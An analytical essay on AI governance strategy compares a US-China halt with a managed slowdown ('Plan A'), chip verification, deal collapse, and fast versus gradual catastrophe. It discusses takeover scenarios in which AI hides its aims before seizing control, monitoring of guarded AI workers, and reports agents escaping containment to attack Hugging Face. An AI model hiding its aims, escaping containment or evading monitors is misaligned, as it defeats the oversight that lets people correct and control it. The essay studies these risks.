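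Other changes came before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure can't explain them. On 4 June, almost seven weeks before it, Obernolte and Trahan published the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 became law the year before, 19 months after Wiener introduced the earlier bill that the governor vetoed. Persistence got a law passed, but without the audits in the earlier bill. These changes are good evidence that political will can change, but they don't show how much another $10 million of advocacy would achieve, because legislators' own interest and the news were changing at the same time.

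The possible gain is large enough that even a small effect could matter. By Greenblatt's figures, a campaign with a 1% chance of moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would cut the risk of takeover by up to 0.68 percentage points. The true gain is probably smaller, since a world capable of Plan A would be more careful in other ways. Plan A also needs international cooperation, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and restraint between countries, especially the latter.

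Timelines also affect how far a funder should treat political will as fixed. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 doesn't have time to wait for a new president, and may do better to campaign in the states or inside AI companies than to campaign for a federal law that the current president could veto.

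## Whether the United States and China can agree to slow down

An American law binds only companies that operate in America. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Proposals for a long slowdown therefore start with a deal between the two countries that others later join.

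Someone who calls international governance tractable is making four claims at once:

- both governments would want a deal
- each could check that the other was complying
- the deal would last long enough to matter
- people would use the extra time well

A funder whose only doubt about a US-China deal is whether compliance can be checked has a reason to pay for inspection technology. Someone who doubts that the deal would last may not want one, because its collapse could leave the world worse off than before.

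### Two draft deals

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement for the open-ended halt they favour. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, recommends a managed slowdown called Plan A, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Greenblatt's Plan A is a separate proposal.

| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
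|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI | No training above 10²⁴ operations; official approval needed above 10²² | A ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together |
| Research | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier | Companies publish everything; regulators decide which methods they may use |
| Chips | Governments find them and monitor their use | The same, while companies build many more |
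| Who decides | An executive council, at first only the United States and China | Each country regulates its own companies and bargains with the others |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of a forbidden project | Each country can destroy the other's new data centres |

The draft agreement's upper limit would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training a dangerous system needs, and because improving algorithms make it possible to train more capable systems with the same amount of computing each year. They concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections might leak secrets.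 They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that the political will doesn't exist.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan, explains the plan's stages. The US and Chinese governments first bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. In the early 2030s they let AI advance as fast as they think is safe, and in the mid-2030s they pause its development at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment under guard. Plan A is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race, since under it the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2037.

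Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo discussed Plan A's chances. The plan's authors think there is a 5–20% chance that it or something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. He recommends it anyway because he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

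### What the two governments have said

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The writer warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

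The essay recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and building trust from there. It does not call for a slowdown. It also opposes a single regulatory model for every country, a position that fits Plan A's national regulators better than the draft agreement's council. But both proposals would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres, which is among the most sensitive forms of cooperation.

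Chinese officials have made milder statements of the same kind. In September the foreign ministry called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", with the United Nations leading, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). In November Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

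The American position is harder to read, because Trump has said nearly opposite things within weeks. At a summit in Washington in September, he and Xi set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because, he said, China wanted to stop an American lead of at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

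Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific. Before the Shenzhen talks, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. So the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has publicly offered to limit its training runs.

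Forecasters didn't expect a treaty soon even before these mixed signals. In an August 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), they put the chance of any treaty that controls or monitors AI development at 17% by 2030 and 36% by 2040. A treaty much weaker than either proposal would count.

### Would both sides gain from a deal?

Two rivals can both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about how to divide the gains from a deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Trump's remark about brakes is almost exactly the reaction Friedman predicts.

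China may also see no need for a deal. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising power might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but replied that a smaller lead would give the United States more reason to sign. That is true, but it would only make China the reluctant party instead of the United States. A deal looks most likely if both governments fear losing control of AI itself, whoever is ahead. The Qiushi essay matters mainly as evidence that some people near the top in Beijing may have begun to fear this.

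### Finding the hidden chips

Compliance is easier to check than for most software, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and only a few factories can make them. Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly through sales records and the huge data centres that house them. Inspection equipment would take one or two years to develop, cost less than $10 billion at first, and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

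The other 1.5% might end up in a secret project. In one branch of the scenario, such a project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, out of about 200 million worldwide. The authors calculate that a project that small would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Plan A can therefore work despite some cheating, provided the open projects finish first.

A halt has less room for error. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the draft agreement's upper limit in 23 days, and 500,000 would reach it in just over an hour. Crossing the limit once wouldn't produce superintelligence, because the limit is set low as a precaution. But a secret project could keep running for as long as the halt lasted, with algorithms that improved every year. Scher and colleagues propose searching for chips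 using supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

They would also restrict research, because a good enough algorithm could make small clusters dangerous. Plan A would instead have companies publish their methods, so that outsiders can spot unsafe work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that researchers might then find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replied that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. Both commenters are right about the danger, which would remain under either policy.

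Plan A's regulators would also have to stop companies from using dangerous methods that anyone can read about. A sceptical commenter imagined a 200-person American agency, busy with complaints about biased models and harm to fish, taking months to notice a risky technique from India that everybody has copied by then. The commenter guessed that such a system could at most halve the rate of algorithmic progress, and was far more confident that governments could control factories.

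Inspection would also reduce privacy. Under Plan A, governments could read most of what passes through AI systems, and the economy would run on those systems. When the critic quoted earlier raised this, the Plan A author answered that the scheme would still work if a much larger share of use were private, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

### If the deal collapses

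Arms-control treaties are a discouraging precedent. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let the last one expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years. Plan A's supporters take this as a reason to finish within a decade or two.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks Plan A would make a collapse of the agreement far more dangerous. The plan holds back software while companies keep building chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares those chips to fuel piled in the path of a fire. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Davidson's figures therefore imply the following for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

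| Deal collapses in | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 times | About 14 hours |

The plan would deal with this problem by letting each country hold the other's new data centres hostage. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted permission.

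Davidson doubts that either country could detect cheating and respond within hours, or that it would choose to respond even if it could. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. In Plan A, that expectation would discourage the victim of cheating from enforcing the deal. If America cheated, China could not destroy America's data centres without losing its own, along with the chip factories and robots that would by then make up most of its economy. Davidson suggests that AI systems might carry out the destruction without human approval. Each government would then have to trust an AI with the decision to bomb, possibly before anyone has solved alignment.

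Davidson leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting software advance slowly. Companies could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas nobody will want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of existing chips. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in plain text are probably easier to supervise than small ones that don't. He is unsure which version is safer and thinks the basic logic of Plan A is sound.

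How much his objection should count depends on the danger without a deal. The risks of catastrophe below are invented.

| | No deal | Slowdown that holds | Slowdown that collapses | Worth trying if the chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 60% | 10% | 70% | 83% |
| Optimist | 10% | 3% | 40% | 19% |

A pessimist should accept a deal even if it will probably fail, because the risk is already so high that a faster intelligence explosion would add little to it. An optimist should refuse a deal unless it is fairly sure to last.

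A collapse could begin with an ordinary disagreement. In the scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban this kind of AI, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president phones Xi, and they shout and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members agreed on procedures for settling disputes so that raw power would matter less. The critic doubts any government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without such procedures.

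The Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to specify, would gladly adopt a better mechanism, and thought that openness and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation even without one. The critic answered that the gap would discourage governments from signing. Radar shows clearly when somebody has launched a missile, the critic argued, but experts would argue for weeks about whether a training method was dangerous, and a leader might use the dispute as an excuse to cripple a rival for other reasons. The author's reply is a good argument that Plan A is better than no plan, but it doesn't explain why a cautious government would sign.

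### Choosing between a halt and a slowdown

Supporters of both proposals want a deal, and three beliefs do most to divide them.

If a deal lasted about a decade, a plain halt would allow ten years of mostly human research before the race resumed. Some supporters of a halt would therefore have governments destroy many existing chips, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them. One commenter on the launch post thought rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed deal. A Plan A author agreed that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a secret project with 100,000 chips could win outright if almost no other chips existed, even though it would hardly matter in a world full of them. The commenter replied that chips seem to wear out in about five years and that spies would probably find the project. Someone who thinks a deal could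 last a century has a further reason to prefer a halt, since the great powers of 2126 may get along much better than today's.

Proposals for a slowdown differ on whether people can safely use AI workers during it. Plan A would keep the workers in data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor the workers, and people would read the workers' reasoning. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years without such help, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues would halt AI development before AI can automate AI research, so their halt would have to last as long as human research takes. One commenter would spend that time raising human intelligence.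 A Plan A author replied that raising it across the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years.

People disagree about a slowdown partly because they disagree about how bad Chinese superintelligence would be. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 80% of computing power before the deal and China has 8%. Under Plan A, those shares become 35% and 20% by 2040, and China also gets the best algorithms. Davidson fears that if the deal then collapsed, China could win the race and one dictator could rule the world, although he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises this one. A halt would also erode the American lead, but without building up China's stock of chips. Which country builds the first superintelligence hardly matters to people who expect it to be misaligned, but it may matter more than anything else to those who expect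 it to obey whoever builds it, and they have the most reason to reject both Plan A and a halt.

### What to fund in the next two years

| View | Projects it favours |
|---|---|
| A halt is necessary and could last | Draft treaties, methods for finding small clusters, limits on research |
| A managed slowdown is better | Inspection devices, secure data centres, tools for guarding AI workers |
| A deal would work, but the governments don't want one yet | Contacts with Chinese experts and officials |
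| A deal would collapse or hand China the lead | No treaty work; domestic rules and security instead |

Inspection technology has the strongest case, because both proposals need it and developing it would take about the full two years of the horizon. Rodriguez and Cox list devices that verify how a data centre uses its chips, kits that limit existing chips to running models instead of training them, and auditing tools that protect users' privacy. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a president decides on a deal in 2028 or 2029, and without a deal superintelligence would arrive in 2030. If engineers began only after the president's decision, they would finish between 2029 and 2031. His group has since brought its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027, so even devices started today may come too late.

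A donation to this work could soon do less good if other funders step in. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement in which leading figures at the big Western AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. If the government agrees, it could outspend every charity in the field. Until then, small grants can sustain engineering teams that a government programme would later need.

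Draft treaties take few resources to write and are useful mainly in a crisis, when leaders suddenly want a text to negotiate from. Two detailed proposals already exist, so filling the gaps in them would be more useful than writing a third general one. The obvious additions are a procedure for settling disputes and an agreed definition of a violation that doesn't depend on experts reaching consensus.

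People who think the main obstacle to an agreement is what people in Beijing believe have the most reason to favor contacts with Chinese experts. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The Center for American Progress urged American officials to discuss loss of control with their Chinese counterparts this autumn, though it expected no treaty. The new incident channel is a practical subject for such conversations, and the attack on Hugging Face is a case they can study.

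People who reject any deal can still support some of these projects. Chip tracking, for example, would help enforce both a treaty and American export controls. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so it would slow down too. One rule he suggests would reserve 80% of a company's computing power for serving customers and leave 20% for research. If he is right about China's dependence, a funder who thinks a treaty has no chance can still support a slowdown by campaigning for it in Washington.

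## Whether catastrophe would come suddenly or gradually

A slowdown appeals most to people who think AI could otherwise outrun every attempt to control it. Others expect the damage to build up over decades, which would leave time to fix problems as they appear. Both groups talk about whether catastrophe would be "sudden", but they may mean any of three things:

- **Fast growth in capability:** AI improves enormously within months or a few years. The usual term is a fast takeoff, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.
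- **Fast harm:** once the damage starts, it spreads within hours or weeks.
- **Harm without warning:** nothing beforehand convinces people that it is coming.

These can occur separately.

| Case | Fast growth in capability | Fast harm | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems gain responsibility over decades while hiding their aims, then seize control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small harms weaken a society for years until one crisis brings it down | No | Only at the end | No |
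| AI passes human level within a year, with public accidents along the way | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI passes human level within a year, but businesses take decades to adopt it | Yes | No | No |

A slow takeoff can still end in an abrupt takeover. A system could pass every test for twenty years while people put it in charge of banks, power grids and armies, then turn on those people within a week. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how many minor disruptions weaken a society until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. Plan A could also turn a slow takeoff into a fast one. Forethought points out that companies would keep discovering and publishing algorithms that regulators then ban, so a government that broke the deal could start using all of them at once.

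Each kind of suddenness calls for different preparation. If capability will grow fast, researchers need to finish their safety methods before takeoff begins. If harm will spread fast, somebody needs the authority to shut systems down without waiting for a group decision. If there will be no warning, funders should pay for tests that look for hidden dangers and for safeguards that don't depend on anyone being alarmed.

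### A rapid takeoff driven by software

The AI Futures Project expects AI progress to stay continuous but to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The case for preparing in advance has three premises:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers.
2. They will then build better AI researchers, which will build better ones still, without having to wait for new chips or for slow experiments in the outside world.
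3. Governments and companies can't design and test new safeguards in the time this takes.

People who accept all three premises want safeguards ready beforehand: secure data centres, monitoring of the AI agents that companies use internally, and clear rules about who can stop a training run. MacAskill and Taylor expect takeoff to be slower the later it begins, so people with late timelines have less reason to accept the third premise.

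The main objection is to the second premise. When AI automates one part of research, the parts it can't do slow down the rest. A shortage of computing power could have the same effect, and Forethought's Tom Davidson takes seriously the possibility that it would prevent a software-driven explosion altogether. AI 2027 accepts that such bottlenecks limit progress today, but argues that the limits will largely disappear once AI can do everything a top researcher can, because it will then move on to each new bottleneck faster than people would.

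The evidence has shifted this year towards people who expect a sudden takeoff. Earlier in 2026, the newsletter Second Thoughts reported that AI's contribution to speeding up its own development was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted by then, according to the *AI 2027* team. Since then, METR has found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI's help. But a doubling is still far short of an intelligence explosion, and people still do the most important parts of the research, where a bottleneck would appear.

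### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control without any takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they couldn't function without people.
2. AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in all three.
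3. Competition will push companies and governments to use the substitute, and those that refuse will lose out.
4. Institutions will then have little reason to look after people, who will no longer have the power to make them do so.

Losses in one area would speed up losses in the others. For example, a culture that admires AI might hand over political decisions sooner.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests how a gradual catastrophe might begin. People will compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less and less, important work could drift away from those values even though people still hold the jobs.

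People who find this argument convincing favour work on taxation, ownership and human oversight of institutions, and some want an index of how much influence people are losing. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI before governments stop depending on workers for revenue.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that most people could gradually lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The few dozen people in charge of leading governments and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and agree to stop. He guesses that total disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

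Davidson also thinks work on gradual harm can wait, because such harm gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from powerful AI. But a takeover or coup may be unstoppable by the time anyone notices it, and whoever is behind it will resist.

Jan Kulveit replied that formal ownership may not bring real control. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another reader objected that English kings lost their powers through rebellions and a beheading, which sounds more like a violent takeover than a gradual slide. Kulveit's stronger point is that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn money by working, but they couldn't if nobody would pay for human labour.

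The best answer to Davidson's advice to wait comes from the token tax proposal. It compares a government that relies on revenue from AI companies to one that relies on oil and has little need of its citizens. The comparison is better evidence that citizens would lose political power than that they would become poor, since two of the examples, Saudi Arabia and Oman, share much of their oil wealth with citizens who have little say in government. But if citizens lose their bargaining power, they may no longer be able to win a token tax. Davidson's argument is therefore a good reason to postpone research that will get easier, such as studies of AI's effect on culture, but not to postpone laws that citizens can win only while governments need them.

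*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas people have usually fought over technologies that threatened them. People act on what they expect, just as depositors who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause an abrupt social break, the "social singularity" of the title, before AI reaches any technical threshold. The local votes against data centres are a mild example of resistance. Resistance might prevent disempowerment, but it could also turn a gradual change into a violent conflict that neither technical safeguards nor a new tax would prevent.

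### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades. Their argument also has three main premises:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it.
2. Deployment is slow, because organisations have to build products, change how they work and learn to avoid mistakes.
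3. People can keep control of AI with ordinary safeguards, even if alignment remains unsolved.

Electricity is their main example of slow deployment. Its effect on productivity was hard to see for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to change their whole layout to benefit. Deployment is also slower where mistakes have serious consequences. One AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate today's AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how fast agents will spread.

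In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, and even if AI learns to improve itself. Evidence of a fast takeoff in software would therefore not change their minds unless fast effects followed.

Slow deployment offers no protection from deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) concedes this and recommends resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Typical projects would use AI to find security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do, pay outsiders who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The paper prefers these to nonproliferation (limiting who can get powerful AI) because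 rivals catch up with the best models within months.

The writer Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy but not about safety. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as blocking a release. They reply that such restrictions fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong, and would have to become ever stricter as AI got cheaper. They note that teenagers could once bring down major websites with simple attacks, and that defenders recovered through better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers.

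The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further than Thompson. It disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that people can put off preparing for dangers that aren't yet immediate.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents did the damage without any business adopting them first, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that harm comes only from deployment. Rules about how customers use AI would not have prevented it. But people caught the attack while the damage was limited and began to correct the failures behind it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

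### What the two camps agree on

At a workshop in July 2025, participants from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and couldn't find any. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), who include three of the AI 2027 authors, then listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. On policy, they agree that:

- governments should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures
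- independent auditors should test models during and after training
- whistleblowers need stronger protection
- governments need staff who understand AI
- nobody should let current AI systems control critical systems on their own
- a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one

Both camps think AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, their term for AI that can do virtually everything people do, at least as well and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They disagree about whether a company could create it mainly by training bigger models in-house, and about whether alignment is essential or one useful safeguard among several.

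A funder who can't decide between the camps can pay for audits, incident reporting and government expertise. Funding decisions about open models are harder, because a compromise might satisfy neither camp. If AI is a normal technology, publishing models' weights helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but if superintelligence is coming, publishing them could make a dangerous system impossible to contain.

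Some of the agreement may already be out of date. In November 2025, everyone involved thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which also makes the prediction about science look too cautious, although a mathematician worked on the proof with Claude. The policy proposals are less affected, since none of them depends on those dates.

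### Warning shots and crisis plans

Preparing for a warning shot prevents a catastrophe only if the incident comes in time, people recognise what it means, and the preparation leads to a better response than they would have managed without it. The value of a crisis plan is roughly the product of the probabilities of these three conditions. The figures below are invented.

| What someone expects | A warning shot comes in time | People recognise it | The plan raises the chance of a good response by | Chance that the plan makes the difference |
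|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, with accidents on the way | 40% | 70% | 50 points | 14.0% |
| Fast takeoff, with AI that hides its aims | 5% | 70% | 50 points | 1.8% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 80% | 15% | 30 points | 3.6% |
| Normal technology | 95% | 80% | 10 points | 7.6% |

Two people who both expect a fast takeoff can disagree by a factor of eight about the value of a crisis plan, because only one of them expects a warning. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment expects plenty of bad news but thinks few people will see the pattern, so on this view an index of human influence may do more good than an emergency drill. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology expects incidents to be common and most responses to be adequate without a special plan.

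The Summit respondent who wanted to prepare for a warning shot chose all their priority sub-fields on that basis. They expected events afterwards to be "highly sensitive to initial conditions", which implies that preparation greatly improves the response. Other attendees' memos proposed crisis action plans and scenario exercises. Someone who thinks governments will react much the same way regardless of preparation should rank this work much lower.

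Past crises suggest that responses vary a lot in quality. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too fast. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. Experts who write a policy before an emergency have time to correct such mistakes. But they may prepare for the wrong emergency, so it is safest to settle in advance what almost any incident would require, such as who investigates, who must share information and who can order a shutdown.

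Whether an event counts as a warning is partly a matter of interpretation, but sceptics can make it easier to judge by saying in advance what would change their minds. One sceptic, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%, or if it created a proven security threat far beyond those seen so far. Another "clear line" would be an AI that escaped, disobeyed its instructions and secretly copied itself to another system. Even a carefully stated test like this can leave room for argument. The attack on Hugging Face met part of it, since the models escaped containment, but hacking a company is not the same as secretly copying themselves to another system.

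Since that attack, OpenAI, state attorneys general and members of both parties in Congress have called for stronger rules, but Congress has not passed any. So in the United States, the hard part now seems to be turning alarm into a good response, and ready-made policies can help with that. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor preparation, warning that a government that neglects resilience will end up taking harsher and less effective measures in a crisis. A president can restrict AI companies almost alone, but helping thousands of hospitals and utilities defend themselves requires money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies.

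### Planning ahead or trial and error

In July 2026, Séb Krier, who works for a frontier developer and used to work for the UK government, criticised Plan A for deciding too much in advance. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which originally accused him of several misrepresentations. After readers complained, it withdrew two of the accusations and softened the tone.

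Krier thinks societies should deal with AI as they have with other technologies, by muddling through and learning from mistakes, except for a few risks, such as biosecurity threats, that deserve precautions. He fears that Plan A would give governments tools for repression. He also argues that people learn about a technology by developing it, so researchers would know much less about AI today if the world had paused at GPT-2, a primitive OpenAI model from 2019.

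The Project answered that Plan A would create more room for trial and error. Companies would keep improving AI until it was about as capable as people could control, and would then have years to experiment before superintelligence, rather than a few months at most under the alternatives. One reader thought this missed Krier's point, because a plan that begins with such large policy commitments is hard to correct.

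Neither side expects a sudden leap. Krier thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive as an uncontrollable jump, and the Project expects a smooth intelligence explosion over months or years. One Plan A author therefore concluded that the real disagreement was over whether superintelligence is possible at all, and that almost everything else followed from that.

This explains part of the dispute, since Krier doubts that AI will soon produce explosive economic growth or replace nearly all labour. But Krier says his objection is less about how capable AI will become than about whether it must be a single agent with its own drives. Believing in superintelligence also doesn't determine whether someone favours planning ahead. Another commenter firmly expects superintelligence and still opposes Plan A, partly because of that expectation.

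Krier's exception for biosecurity suggests a better explanation, which is that trial and error works only when people survive their errors and have time to learn from them. An engineered pandemic doesn't require superintelligence, but it could kill millions before anyone corrected the mistake that allowed it. A smooth takeoff that lasted only months could leave as little time to learn as a sudden leap, given that California took 19 months to turn its first AI safety bill into a weaker law. Even a slow takeoff would leave no chance to correct mistakes if AI systems hid their aims until nobody could stop them.

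Another argument for planning, besides speed, is Astral Codex Ten's claim that people can't react sensibly to events unless they know what they are aiming for. But this supports having a clear goal more than a detailed timetable, and one of Plan A's authors conceded in a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that, beyond the deal's core terms, countries would "just have to muddle through". Both sides would therefore settle some rules in advance and improvise the rest. Krier would set rules in advance only for narrow dangers such as engineered pandemics, while the Project would also set them for data centres and AI research.

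## Which beliefs reorder the ranking

Krier and the AI Futures Project disagree about several beliefs at once, as most people in these debates do. This makes it harder to find a crux, because whether one belief can change a ranking often depends on another. For example, someone's view of how hard alignment is might determine whether they put research or diplomacy first if they think an international agreement is possible, but make no difference if they think it is hopeless.

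### How one belief can make another irrelevant

Suppose a funder can pay for either alignment research or groundwork for an international agreement, such as inspection devices and draft treaties. Let h be the chance that alignment is hard and q the chance that an agreement is feasible. All numbers in this example are invented.

alignment research = 4 − 3h

groundwork = q(5 + 15h)

Research is worth 4 units if alignment is easy and 1 unit if it is hard, because researchers may not finish in time however much the funder pays. If an agreement is feasible, the groundwork for it is worth 20 units when alignment is hard and 5 units when alignment is easy, since an agreement would still reduce misuse.

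| Chance that an agreement is feasible (q) | Research and groundwork at h = 20% | Research and groundwork at h = 80% | Order reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 and 0.4 | 1.6 and 0.85 | No value of h |
| 20% | 3.4 and 1.6 | 1.6 and 3.4 | h = 50% |
| 80% | 3.4 and 6.4 | 1.6 and 13.6 | No value of h |

In the top row, research ranks above groundwork unless alignment is certain to be hard, in which case they tie. In the bottom row, groundwork ranks above research unless alignment is certain to be easy, in which case they tie. Two people who put h at 20% and 80% would therefore both fund research in the top row and groundwork in the bottom row, but would fund different projects in the middle row.

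Plan A's supporters give something like their plan a 5–20% chance of happening. In this example, the difficulty of alignment could never reverse the order if q were 5%, but would reverse it at the halfway point if q were 20%.

Trust in developers also affects the ranking. If companies adopt only half of the research, its value falls to 2 − 1.5h, and at q = 20% the order reverses at about h = 22% instead of 50%. A funder who puts h at 30% would then switch from research to groundwork without changing their mind about alignment or diplomacy. Distrust also shifts the range of q in which h can reverse the order, from 5–80% with full adoption to 2.5–40% with half adoption.

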